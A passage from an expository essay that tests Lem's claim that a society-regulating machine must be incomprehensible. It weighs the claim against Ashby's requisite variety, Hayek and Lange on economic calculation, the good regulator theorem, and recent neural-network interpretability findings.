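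Taylor says the Federal Reserve also needs more than a simple rule when there are unusual shocks. After the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, it supplied banks with extra reserves and eased interest rates to restore confidence, although neither inflation nor output justified this under the formula. In a deep enough slump, the formula gives a negative interest rate, as the last row of the table shows, but a central bank can't push rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend it.

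So the routine part of regulating inflation can be simple, but only within a much larger system that includes the committee, the statisticians and the public. That system may well be as complex as Lem's premise requires, but most of it existed before Taylor wrote down his formula, and its complexity is no reason to build a complex machine.

### A limited tautology

None of these examples refutes the law of requisite variety. Whenever a simple regulator copes with a large system, a defender of the law can say that the disturbances had less variety than people thought, or that something else absorbed them. This may make the law seem suspicious. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology", a statement that is true only because of how its terms are defined. According to Dewhurst, people who treat the law as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena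 that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. Dewhurst allows that it offers one strategy among others for certain control problems.

Ashby probably wouldn't have objected to the word "tautology", since he wrote that the law owed nothing to experiment. He compared cybernetics to geometry, whose truths don't depend on what objects exist. A surveyor who measures the angles of a flat triangle and gets a total of 190 degrees knows that something has gone wrong, because the angles must add up to 180. Similarly, an economist can use the law to rule out a plan without trying it.

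A defender can also point out that nothing can contradict a tautology. The contradictory phenomena, such as a tortoise's shell, must therefore be cases that fall outside the law's conditions, or in which somebody has counted disturbances that needed no separate response. A designer who knew only the slogan that variety destroys variety might well miss options, for example by adding responses to a controller when insulation would have been cheaper. But Ashby's own book covers passive defences, constraint and lower standards.

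Dewhurst's charge is harder to answer when people apply the law to a society. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two states of the environment as different only if they require different responses. With that definition the law can't fail, but it predicts nothing until somebody has counted those states without looking at how well a regulator performs. A photographer can count twenty subjects before choosing a camera, but nobody seems to have made such a count for a national economy, so the law fits the Taylor rule's successes and failures equally well.

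Lem's premise that a regulator of society must be very complex could be false, and he can't rely on the certainty of Ashby's law to support it. If he means only that a regulator needs enough different responses, he is right, but it doesn't follow that the regulator must be very complex.

### How much to regulate, and how tightly

A weaker premise still holds, which is that a regulator needs more capacity the more of social life it must control and the more tightly it must control it. Suppose that, without regulation, disturbances could push an essential variable to any of 16 levels, and that nothing absorbs the disturbances. The regulator needs at least four responses (2 bits) if any of four levels is acceptable, and at least 16 (4 bits) if only one is. For ten such variables with independent disturbances, the minimum is 20 bits under the looser standard, or about a million combined responses,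 and 40 bits under the stricter one, or about a trillion.

A regulator with a trillion combinations need not be hard to build or understand. If the ten variables are loosely coupled, ten separate regulators with 16 responses each supply all 40 bits, and a clerk could read the 160 responses in a few minutes. The task becomes difficult when the right response for one variable depends on the state of the other nine, because then nobody can divide the work among separate regulators.

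Lem's comparison of a complex civilisation to a living body implies that societies are becoming more like one. If so, they will find it harder to lower their standards or to regulate one part at a time. But this claim needs evidence about how economies develop, which cybernetics alone cannot supply. His premise is most plausible for the ruling machine itself, whose many tasks all affect one another. A central bank can do much of its work with a simple formula because its job is far smaller, and it leaves the price of bread and the number of steelworkers to others.

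## The view that no central regulator can match a society

Bakers, millers and millions of customers together set the price of bread, with no one in charge. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, thought that a large economy could work well only in this way. Like Lem, he believed that a society is more complex than any one person can grasp. Lem inferred from this that people would need a regulator more complex than themselves, rather than the great many small regulators, each acting on local information, that Hayek thought necessary.

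### The classifier and what it classifies

Hayek first developed his argument about complexity by considering the brain. *The Sensory Order* (1952) treats perception as classification and explanation as a more elaborate kind of classification, in which the brain builds a model of what it is explaining. The model has to represent how each part would behave in many arrangements besides the present one.

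Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifier's by the number of classes it can respond to differently. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by weight, size and destination, each with ten possible values. Any one parcel belongs to three classes, but the machine must be able to distinguish 10³, or 1,000, combinations. He concludes that a classifier must always be more complex than what it classifies, so no brain can fully explain itself or an equally complex brain. A more complex brain might explain a human one, but it could not fully explain itself either.

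He gives the example of a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, and 499,999,999 pairs that add up to 999,999,998. Together these make 999,999,999 calculations, which is already the highest number the machine can show, so it could never display how many calculations it can do.

The parcel count proves less than Hayek wanted, because it counts attributes for the parcel but combinations for the machine. Measured in bits, the 1,000 possible parcels and the machine's 1,000 responses each have a variety of about 10. A classifier needs only as much variety as the whole range of things it has to tell apart, which is close to what Ashby's law requires of a regulator.

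Hayek's conclusion about self-explanation is better supported if understanding requires a complete model, as Ashby thought it did. A brain made of 100 on-off switches would have 2¹⁰⁰ states. If even one switch were needed for something else, the remaining 99 would have only half as many states, too few for a complete model of the whole brain.

Hayek's argument that the brain cannot explain itself rules out only an explanation in full detail, not what he calls an "explanation of the principle". Most people can explain how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a steady speed, though they couldn't predict where the hands of a particular clock will be. Physicists know how waves form but will probably never predict the shape of one wave in mid-ocean. Hayek regards the limit on predicting waves as a practical one, which better methods may push back, but he regards the brain's inability to explain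 itself as absolute.

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", published in 1964, the same year as Lem's book, Hayek applied the distinction to societies. He measured the complexity of a pattern by the smallest number of elements that can produce its characteristic features, and by that measure societies are very complex. Social scientists can predict what kind of pattern will appear, but seldom the particular events. An economist can predict, for example, that a low legal limit on rents will lead to a shortage of flats, but not who will fail to find one.

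### Hayek's premises beside Lem's

| Point | Lem | Hayek |
|---|---|---|
| Premise about complexity | Only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system | A classifier must be more complex than anything it classifies |
| Support for the premise | None | A count of classes |
| What people cannot know | How the regulator works inside | How a mind or an economy works in detail |
| Why they cannot know it | They don't need to; later, nobody could | The brain is not complex enough to hold the model |
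| What they can still know | Inputs and outputs | The principle |
| Whether they can build a machine that surpasses them | Yes, without a theory of it | Logically possible, if they know the principle |
| Who should run the economy | People, with machines to advise them | Many people with local knowledge, linked by prices |

Hayek's premise concerns explanation, while Lem's concerns control, and Ashby had shown that control can require much less variety than a complete model. Even if Hayek's theorem is right, it does not rule out regulating an economy from the centre. It implies only that nobody who did so would understand the economy in detail, and Lem would have agreed with that.

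Hayek and Lem are closest on the subject of machines. Hayek allows that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that could predict what a brain will do, though no brain could do so unaided. He compares it with a calculating machine, whose designers don't know the answers in advance but know that the answers will follow the rules they built in. Hayek's machine is very like Lem's intelligence amplifier, except that Hayek's builders know the principle and Lem's may not. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, which presents his theory of mind as a defence of markets, attributes to him the claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, but this contradicts his passage on machines in *The Sensory Order*.

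The resemblance may come partly from shared sources. In *The Road to Servomechanisms*, a study of Hayek's debt to cybernetics, Oliva (2015) writes that Hayek and Ashby both attended a 1961 symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois. The symposium papers were published in *Principles of Self-Organization*, which includes the paper by Pask that Lem cited.

Hayek's theorem is a weak argument against a ruling machine because it sets a limit on brains that machines might exceed. His better argument is older and has little to do with complexity.

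### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever knows every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. He agrees that if one did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic, but says that society faces a different problem because this knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a warehouse has surplus stock. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

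A planning office would have to collect these facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A monthly total of unused shipping space doesn't help a merchant who needs cargo space in a particular port on Thursday. Hayek concludes that the planner must somehow leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

Oliva, like many later readers, describes much of this as tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. Hayek's essay doesn't use the term, and several of his examples are easy to put into words. The shipper could report a half-empty hold in one sentence, but the fact matters to few people and only for a few days. Other cases do fit, such as a foreman who knows which of two fitters will keep calm in a breakdown but has never had occasion to say so.

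The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and in Hayek's view he learns it from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin economise or switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and so the adjustment spreads. Perhaps only a handful of people know what started it. In Ashby's terms, each firm is a small regulator with its own solvency as an essential variable, and the variety needed to cope with the shortage is spread across all the firms.

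Hayek later called this process negative feedback, the cybernetic term for a response that reduces the error that set it off. According to Oliva, he thought it depended on prices that are free to move and on a fairly stable background of law and custom. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already rejected the idea that free competition is homeostatic. He saw "no homeostasis whatever" in the cycle of boom and failure. But Wiener was looking at the economy as a whole, which can swing between boom and slump even while a rise in the price of tin corrects a shortage of tin. Hayek claimed only that people adjust in the right direction, not that they do so perfectly.

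The reason tin has become scarce can matter to its users, though Hayek says it doesn't. If a flood has closed the mine for a month, a manufacturer should run down its stocks, but if the mine is exhausted, it should redesign its products. Today's price may be the same in both cases, so a manufacturer relying on price alone could not tell which to do. Cockshott and Cottrell examine this kind of information loss in a chapter of *Against Hayek* (2007) that treats prices as a telecommunications system. Contracts for tin to be delivered next year would restore some of the missing information, but only where somebody trades them.

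### The person at the top

Yaneer Bar-Yam reaches a conclusion like Hayek's from the structure of organisations. In *Complexity rising*, Bar-Yam (2002) considers an idealised hierarchy in which people coordinate only through their superiors. If two workers under different managers want to do something together, the request has to go up to the first boss they share and come down again. The largest divisions can therefore respond to one another only through the person at the top. He infers that the divisions' joint behaviour can't be more complex than that person.

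In Bar-Yam's account, a hierarchy amplifies the scale of what one individual can do but not its complexity. This was enough for a Roman legion, because thousands of men marching in step have a large-scale effect but an order to turn left is simple. A car factory is harder to direct, because the workers do different things that have to fit together. When a task is too complex for one individual to direct, people need lateral links so they can coordinate without going to the top. He cites the instability of dictatorships, communism and corporate hierarchies as signs that societies have become too complex for hierarchical control.

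The limit applies only to coordination across the whole organisation, which one person must be able to follow. A foreman can coordinate two workshops without the director hearing of it, so the organisation as a whole may do far more than its director could follow.

Bar-Yam also assumes that the head is human. Suppose an economy has ten million firms, and each needs one instruction a day chosen from 16 possibilities, or 4 bits. That comes to 40 million bits a day. The general in Ashby's exercise, who could dictate 360,000 bits a day, would need 111 days to issue one day's orders. A computer can send the same 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, in about a second. If a hierarchy can be only as complex as its controller, people could replace the controller with something more complex. Bar-Yam's argument therefore leads to networks only if nobody can build Lem's machine.

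Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, give a reason that applies whoever is in charge. As reports move up a hierarchy, each level filters out the details that small decisions require. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics. Norman and Bar-Yam still see a use for hierarchies. A body dodges a car using nerves and muscles under central direction, and fights bacteria using immune cells that act largely on their own. Neither system could do the other's job, as one would expect from the multi-scale law of requisite variety.

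### Lange's reply

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, had been arguing with Hayek since the 1930s. The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a set of simultaneous equations could describe the prices of a planned economy in balance. By Lange's account, Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could in practice solve thousands of such equations. Lange answered that planners could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when demand fell short.

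Suppose that at a price p customers want 100 − 5p loaves and bakers offer 20 + 3p. The two amounts are equal at a price of 10. Planners who start at 6 find that customers want 70 loaves and bakers offer 38, so 32 are missing. If they raise the price by 0.1 for every missing loaf, it goes to 9.2, then 9.84, then 9.97, and they never have to know either formula. But if they adjust it by 0.3 for every loaf of shortage or surplus, it rises to 15.6, falls to 2.16 and then rises to about 21, moving further from 10 each time.

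In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his task would now be much simpler because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device "of the preelectronic age" that was slow and might oscillate or never settle. People gain and lose money while a market searches for the right prices, but a computer can try out wrong prices without harming anyone.

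He did not want to abolish the market. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and that the market could handle them better. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, and he saw no point in replacing them. But he thought markets were poor guides to long-term investment, because present prices reflect present conditions and a big investment changes those conditions. His example was the television industry, which created the demand for television sets. Instead, planners would choose an objective, such as the greatest growth in national income over a certain period, and a computer would work out the corresponding prices.

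### Computing power, information or goals

The calculation debate, as economists call this dispute, runs together three difficulties, and progress in computing and AI has affected them unequally.

Computing power is now the least of a central planner's problems. Suppose an economy has a million products, each made from 100 others in fixed proportions. To work out how much of everything to make, a planner can start with the final goods, add the inputs they require, then add the inputs to those inputs, and so on. A hundred rounds take about ten billion multiplications, which a laptop can do within a minute. Choosing which projects to build is harder. With 100 projects that must either be built or not, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and shortcuts don't always find the best one. But markets can't avoid this problem either, and investors also settle for less than the best combination.

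The information is harder to get. Hayek assumed that a central authority would work from statistics, but that assumption is now dated. A sensor can immediately report that a ship's hold is half empty, and an AI model can read millions of messages, invoices and photographs without first reducing them to a few categories. The knowledge of time and place that people already write down, or could easily record, can now reach a central authority.

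The planner would still lack three kinds of knowledge. Some, such as the foreman's judgement of his fitters, may not be recorded anywhere. Some arises only when somebody has to act, as when a supplier fails and a manager telephones round to find out what she can use instead. And some may be withheld, because people can have reasons to mislead the planner. If a factory could make 100 machines a month and its manager expects the plan to demand whatever she reports, she may report 80. A better computer would still be working from the 80, unless it could infer the truth from the factory's use of electricity or steel, and managers who knew that would have a reason to disguise those figures too. Lem describes how managers in planned economies got round the plan through personal connections, which suggests how inventive they can be.

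Even complete information would not settle what the economy is for. Hayek writes of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Lange has the planners set the objective. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* takes the required bundle of outputs as given and explicitly leaves aside how anyone arrives at it.

Suppose three voters rank a hospital, new housing and a railway. The first prefers them in that order. The second puts housing first, then the railway, then the hospital. The third puts the railway first, then the hospital, then housing. Majorities prefer the hospital to housing, housing to the railway, and the railway to the hospital. Even with every voter's true ranking, a computer could not find a majority choice, so someone has to decide on a rule for settling it.

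Markets give people influence in proportion to what they can spend, so someone with 1,000 a week to spend has ten times the influence of someone with 100. Hayek's price system thus avoids having a planner rank everyone's goals, but it does not treat those goals equally. Whether its ranking is better than a planner's is a moral and political question. More capable AI does less to reduce this difficulty than the other two.

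### Another regulator that nobody understands

A market is also rather like a black box, which is a difficulty for anyone who turns to markets because a ruling machine would be one. Hayek says that people stumbled on the price system "without understanding it", and that those whom prices guide usually don't know why they do what they do. He quotes with approval the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Lem's man jumping over the ditch is a similar example. Bar-Yam (2011), in *Dynamics Complex Systems*, likewise writes that individuals "cannot fully understand" the social and economic processes around them, although being part of a larger whole protects them from many dangers.

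Economists understand the principle of a market, as the example of the loaves shows, but they lack the detail. The builders of a central machine might likewise understand well how it learns but have little idea why it closed a particular steelworks. Distributing control among millions of people doesn't make the result easier to understand.

Dividing decisions among many people changes what happens when something goes wrong. If one computer orders all the flour for a city and fails on one day in a hundred, the whole city goes without bread three or four days a year. If 1,000 bakeries each order their own flour and each fails as often as the computer, about ten are short on a typical day, and their customers can go to another bakery nearby. Hayek describes the economy as relying on such substitutions, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver.

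Mistakes are also easier to correct locally. A baker who orders too much flour sees it spoil and orders less, without needing to understand demand across the city. A firm that keeps making mistakes goes bankrupt, and others take over its customers even if nobody works out what it did wrong. This is wasteful, as the biologist Garrett Hardin stressed when he compared markets with natural selection. Oliva quotes his view that the waste itself does the regulating. A ruling machine could experiment too, but if it tried a policy on a whole country, no part of the country would be left without the policy to show what would have happened otherwise.

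Both advantages depend on how separate the small regulators are. A thousand bakeries that buy from one mill, borrow from one bank or use the same ordering software can all fail at once. Competing pricing programs can also jointly cause harm that none of their owners intended. Having no centre does not guarantee freedom either. If every lender in town follows the same rule, a person they all turn down has no central office to appeal to. Goodwin's *Is the Network a Brain?*, a review of Pickering's book on British cybernetics, recalls the media theorist Alexander Galloway's term "reticular fallacy" for the belief that decentralised organisations are necessarily less repressive.

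Local correction also requires that the harm reach whoever caused it. The baker pays for his own spoiled flour, but a factory whose smoke blows over the next town loses nothing by it, so it has no financial reason to stop. An epidemic or a run on the banks spreads faster than individual firms or households can correct it. A society still needs somebody who can act for the whole of it in cases like these, and such cases become more common as its parts depend more closely on one another.

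## Does complexity put a machine beyond its builders' understanding?

Whether a ruling machine would be beyond its builders' understanding depends on what they would have to know about it. Hayek's economist, who can predict a shortage of flats but not who will go without one, similarly understands the housing market in one sense but not in another. Lem doesn't settle what the builders would have to know. He writes of people not knowing a machine's construction diagram, its inner states, its algorithm, or the function that links its inputs to its outputs, and he treats these as much the same thing.

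### Four senses of understanding

Ashby's definition of understanding is the most demanding, because it requires a complete model of the machine in one person's head. Under this definition, Lem's inference from complexity to incomprehensibility is valid, provided that the regulator has as many states as the society. But the definition also puts many machines that nobody finds mysterious beyond understanding. One kilobyte of computer memory has 8,192 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, so its number of possible states has 2,467 digits. Engineers understand memory chips very well without having a mental counterpart for every state.

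The engineers know the memory's design principle, which is that each cell keeps its value until a signal changes it. A larger memory has vastly more states but works on the same principle. If understanding means knowing the principle, Lem's conclusion doesn't follow from complexity. It would follow only if complex machines needed complicated principles, but a machine can be very large because it repeats one simple design many times.

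People often want to answer only specific questions about what a machine will do, such as whether it could ever cut off a city's water or what it would do if the harvest failed. Some of these questions can be answered without a model of the machine. For example, if a metal stop prevents a valve from closing completely, some water will always get through, whatever the software does. Other questions are very hard even for tiny machines, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard they are to answer here too.

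Knowledge can also be spread over a community, as Lem accepts in the case of lifts and televisions. For his argument to hold for shared knowledge, the machine would have to be too complex for specialists who divide the work, as well as for any one person. That might happen if its parts affected one another so closely that nobody could study one without the rest. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. If every group of three behaved in its own way, a thousand specialists would make little progress, but if each part affected only ten others, each specialist would have ten connections to learn. Lem describes a complex machine as one in which many quantities matter, and both of these machines fit that description.

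### A million rows and one line

Suppose that a regulator is a printed list of disturbances and responses, like the 1,024-row list that a clerk could check, but with a million rows. It has almost 20 bits of variety. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each row would need 2,778 hours to read it, or nearly 350 eight-hour days, and would remember very little of it. A thousand clerks could divide up the list and read it in under three hours. One sentence is enough to explain how the regulator works, and anyone can look up its response to a listed disturbance.

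The clerks might still not know why the responses work. If somebody had filled in the list by trial and error, the clerks could read the instruction in row 412,006 to lower the tax on diesel without knowing how this helps. But their ignorance would be about the society, and they would still know everything about the machine.

In a passage that Brown quotes, Lem himself describes a much larger table, a machine like a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers to all possible questions. One person listening to a recording every second would need about three million years to hear them all, but the machine is easy to understand. Its weakness is that it is wasteful. It can't refer back to an earlier question, and taking account of just one would require 10²⁸ recordings. It also can't pool its answers to similar questions. Its designer therefore adds ways to link facts and to recognise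 the same content in different words, until the result is an ordinary intelligent machine.

Lem tells this story to ask when the machine became conscious, but it is just as useful for asking when people stopped being able to follow it. The number of different answers need not rise during the redesign, but the same parts come to serve many answers, so nobody can trace one answer without running into parts that also do other jobs. The machine gets harder to follow as it gets more compact, which is nearly the opposite of what Lem's argument requires.

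A short rule can cause the opposite difficulty. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat:

x → 4x(1 − x)

A schoolchild can learn in a minute a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Yet after ten rounds, a starting number of 0.300 gives 0.04, while 0.301 gives 0.62. A small error doubles on average in each round, so an error of one part in a million grows to fill the whole range in about twenty rounds. This is a standard example of chaotic dynamics, which Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, names among the things that make prediction, mechanistic understanding and design inherently difficult. Here only prediction is difficult, since anyone can know the mechanism completely. Some predictions are still easy, because the number always stays between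 0 and 1 and, from almost any starting point, spends half its time above one half.

Lem argued that very complex systems have no algorithm because they may respond differently when a situation recurs. A system that followed this rule would have a one-line algorithm, yet an observer who could measure only to three decimal places would see it respond differently to what looked like the same situation.

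### A regulator as a model of what it regulates

Lem's argument would be stronger if a regulator of society had to contain society's complexity. A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System* (1970) is often taken to show that it must. If the theorem does apply, it could also help the builders, who might learn about society by reading the machine's model of it.

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. The regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain, and the rest of the system is the bird and the gun. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, so the best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes least varied.

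The proof starts by supposing that, in a certain state of the system, the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A occurs in 60 per cent of all cases and B in 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. By favouring the response that leads to A, the regulator could change the proportions to 70 and 30 per cent, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. A regulator that mixes outcomes in this way is therefore not optimal. In an optimal regulator, every response to a given state leads to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them and do just as well. This leaves the simplest optimal regulator, whose response is a function of the system's state.

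This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A "model" here is any rule that assigns a response to each state, and the rule may assign the same response to many states. A thermostat that switches the heater on below 36.5°C is a model of the water-bath in this sense, though a very poor one. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always makes it also counts as a model, although it carries no information about the system. The paper's abstract calls the regulator and system isomorphic, which suggests a one-to-one match between their states, but the proof establishes only the looser relation described above.

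Conant and Ashby saw part of the difficulty. They remark that, with so many definitions of isomorphism, one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions. They also point out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, but it is then unnecessarily complex. This exception matters for trained machines, because training rewards good results and seldom finds the simplest way to get them. Under Conant and Ashby's measure of success, a hunter who missed every bird by exactly a metre would also count as a perfect regulator, because his outcomes would not vary.

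John Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that the regulator in the proof has access to the whole state of the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives incomplete data and has to store a summary before it is given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that loses nothing useful is equivalent to a full list of how probable each state is, given the data, which is far closer to what people usually mean by a model.

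Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related result in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They consider an agent that can reach many different goals in its environment, including goals that take many steps, with a limited rate of failure. An observer can work out from the agent's choices alone roughly how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. To find out how often pulling a lever opens a gate, for example, the observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: that the gate opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice switches at around k = 70, the lever works about 70 per cent of the time. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model of how its actions change the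 environment.

This result is a problem for Lem's argument, because it means people can learn from a capable black box without opening it. Builders could learn about society by questioning the regulator, much as Lem wanted scientists to question machines that only modelled society. But they could not learn the whole model this way, because a society has too many possible states to ask about them all.

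A regulator may also work well without the kind of model its builders would like. Lem's machine spreads the tooth medicine by a rule that connects statistics to policies. That connection is all Conant and Ashby's theorem requires, and the rule contains nothing about genes.

### Limits on explanation

Some machines have no explanation simpler than themselves, and a counting argument shows that this is true of nearly all possible machines. A table of a million yes-or-no answers, for example, can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. There are far fewer short descriptions than tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be described in more than ten bits less than the table itself takes up. Lem's sage could not have condensed the king's library if it had been like the rest of these tables.

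But builders don't choose a regulator's table at random. A machine that responds well to new cases must have captured some regularity in them, which an explanation can describe more briefly than a list can. How much shorter the explanation is depends on the machine, so the argument sets no general limit on what builders can explain.

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved another limit in 1953. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a certain property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem is about a method that works for all programs, including very short ones, so it does not show that people can never be sure what an advanced machine will do, as is sometimes argued. The machine's builders need an answer for only one program, and they can choose one that makes the answer easy to find.

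In practice, a more serious problem is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. For example, a landing light may be on when exactly one of two switches is up. The circuit might check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Or it might check for two separate cases, the first switch up with the second down, and the reverse. Nobody can tell which by trying the switches. Opening the circuit would settle it, but with a large network people can look at every internal number and still divide the computation into steps in more than one way.

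Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers must deal with this problem to understand why their field is so prone to false discoveries. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. The title refers to a 2009 experiment where neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance. With 10,000 spots and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, for example, about ten would seem to respond by chance alone.

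Méloux and colleagues report a similar fault in several popular interpretability methods, which produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random and which have learned nothing to explain. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is, and testing it against rival explanations. This would make interpretability slower and its results less exciting, but the proposal assumes that people can find out how these systems work.

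### Trained networks and Lem's black box

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up numbers from other neurons, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on a result, its activation. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. People write the training program and choose the data, but nobody chooses the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes large language models as "grown, not built". Lem described perceptrons in much the same way, and he was right that people could build a useful machine without first having a theory of how it worked.

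His black box describes the result less accurately. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a person with the computer can see every neuron and connection, and which neurons are active when the model answers a question. They can also switch off a neuron, run the same question again, and see what changes. None of this is possible with a sealed box or a society. The builders have this access, though a user who reaches a commercial model over the internet faces something like a sealed box.

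These networks also have an algorithm in Lem's strict sense. With the same weights and the same random choices, the same input leads to the same output, apart from small rounding differences. Every step is a simple operation such as multiplication or addition, and a person could in principle do them all on paper. Lem's premise that very complex systems have no algorithm is therefore false of the most complex machines people have built so far. However, having the algorithm has not enabled their builders to understand them.

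Complexity doesn't seem to be the main reason they are opaque, because small networks that regulate nothing have been just as hard to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) cites a 2023 study of a single-layer language model by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers scored how interpretable its neurons were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

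Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also reports the reverse case, in which a network became readable without getting smaller. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network that classifies images. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. The smaller ones used coarser categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If this is right, the original was hard to interpret because of its design and the tools people used to study it.

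The data may matter more than either, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. This would restore some of the force of Lem's argument. A network trained to run an economy would learn from economic records, and if tangled data make for a tangled network, some of society's complexity would pass into the regulator through its training data, not because of Ashby's law.

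### What researchers can read

In March 2025 researchers could explain some, but not most, of a large model's answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of units that were easier to label than the model's own neurons. They drew *attribution graphs*, diagrams of which units had influenced which others in producing an answer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

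One graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. Some units computed the answer's approximate size, while others computed that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like Lem's man jumping over a ditch, the model could not describe the mathematics behind what it did, but in its case other people wrote the mathematics down.

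By late 2026 some researchers had gone back to studying neurons, with better results than they had expected. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that sends each piece of text to only some of its parts, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of what each one did. Given a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling whether a passage made the neuron fire or was random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

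Predicting a neuron's behaviour is a harder test of a description than sounding right, but 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the description is wrong 5 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The description would predict firing in about 51 of the 1,000 passages, and the neuron would fire in only one of those.

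Cammarata makes a broader estimate from preliminary audits of another open model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and about 90 per cent of these "poles" seem to have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and measures, and Cammarata acknowledges that the newer one depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

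*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, a combination that makes sense because the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

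Larger models still take longer to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, a word or piece of a word, if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who spent ten seconds reading each neuron's description would need 39 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the smallest model and 794 hours in the largest.

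These figures support Lem if understanding a machine means one person can keep all of it in mind. They show less clearly that complexity is the cause. A Granite model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) needs about 121,000 neurons for each token, while an OLMo model with 7 billion needs about 105,000, so the smaller model would take longer to explain.

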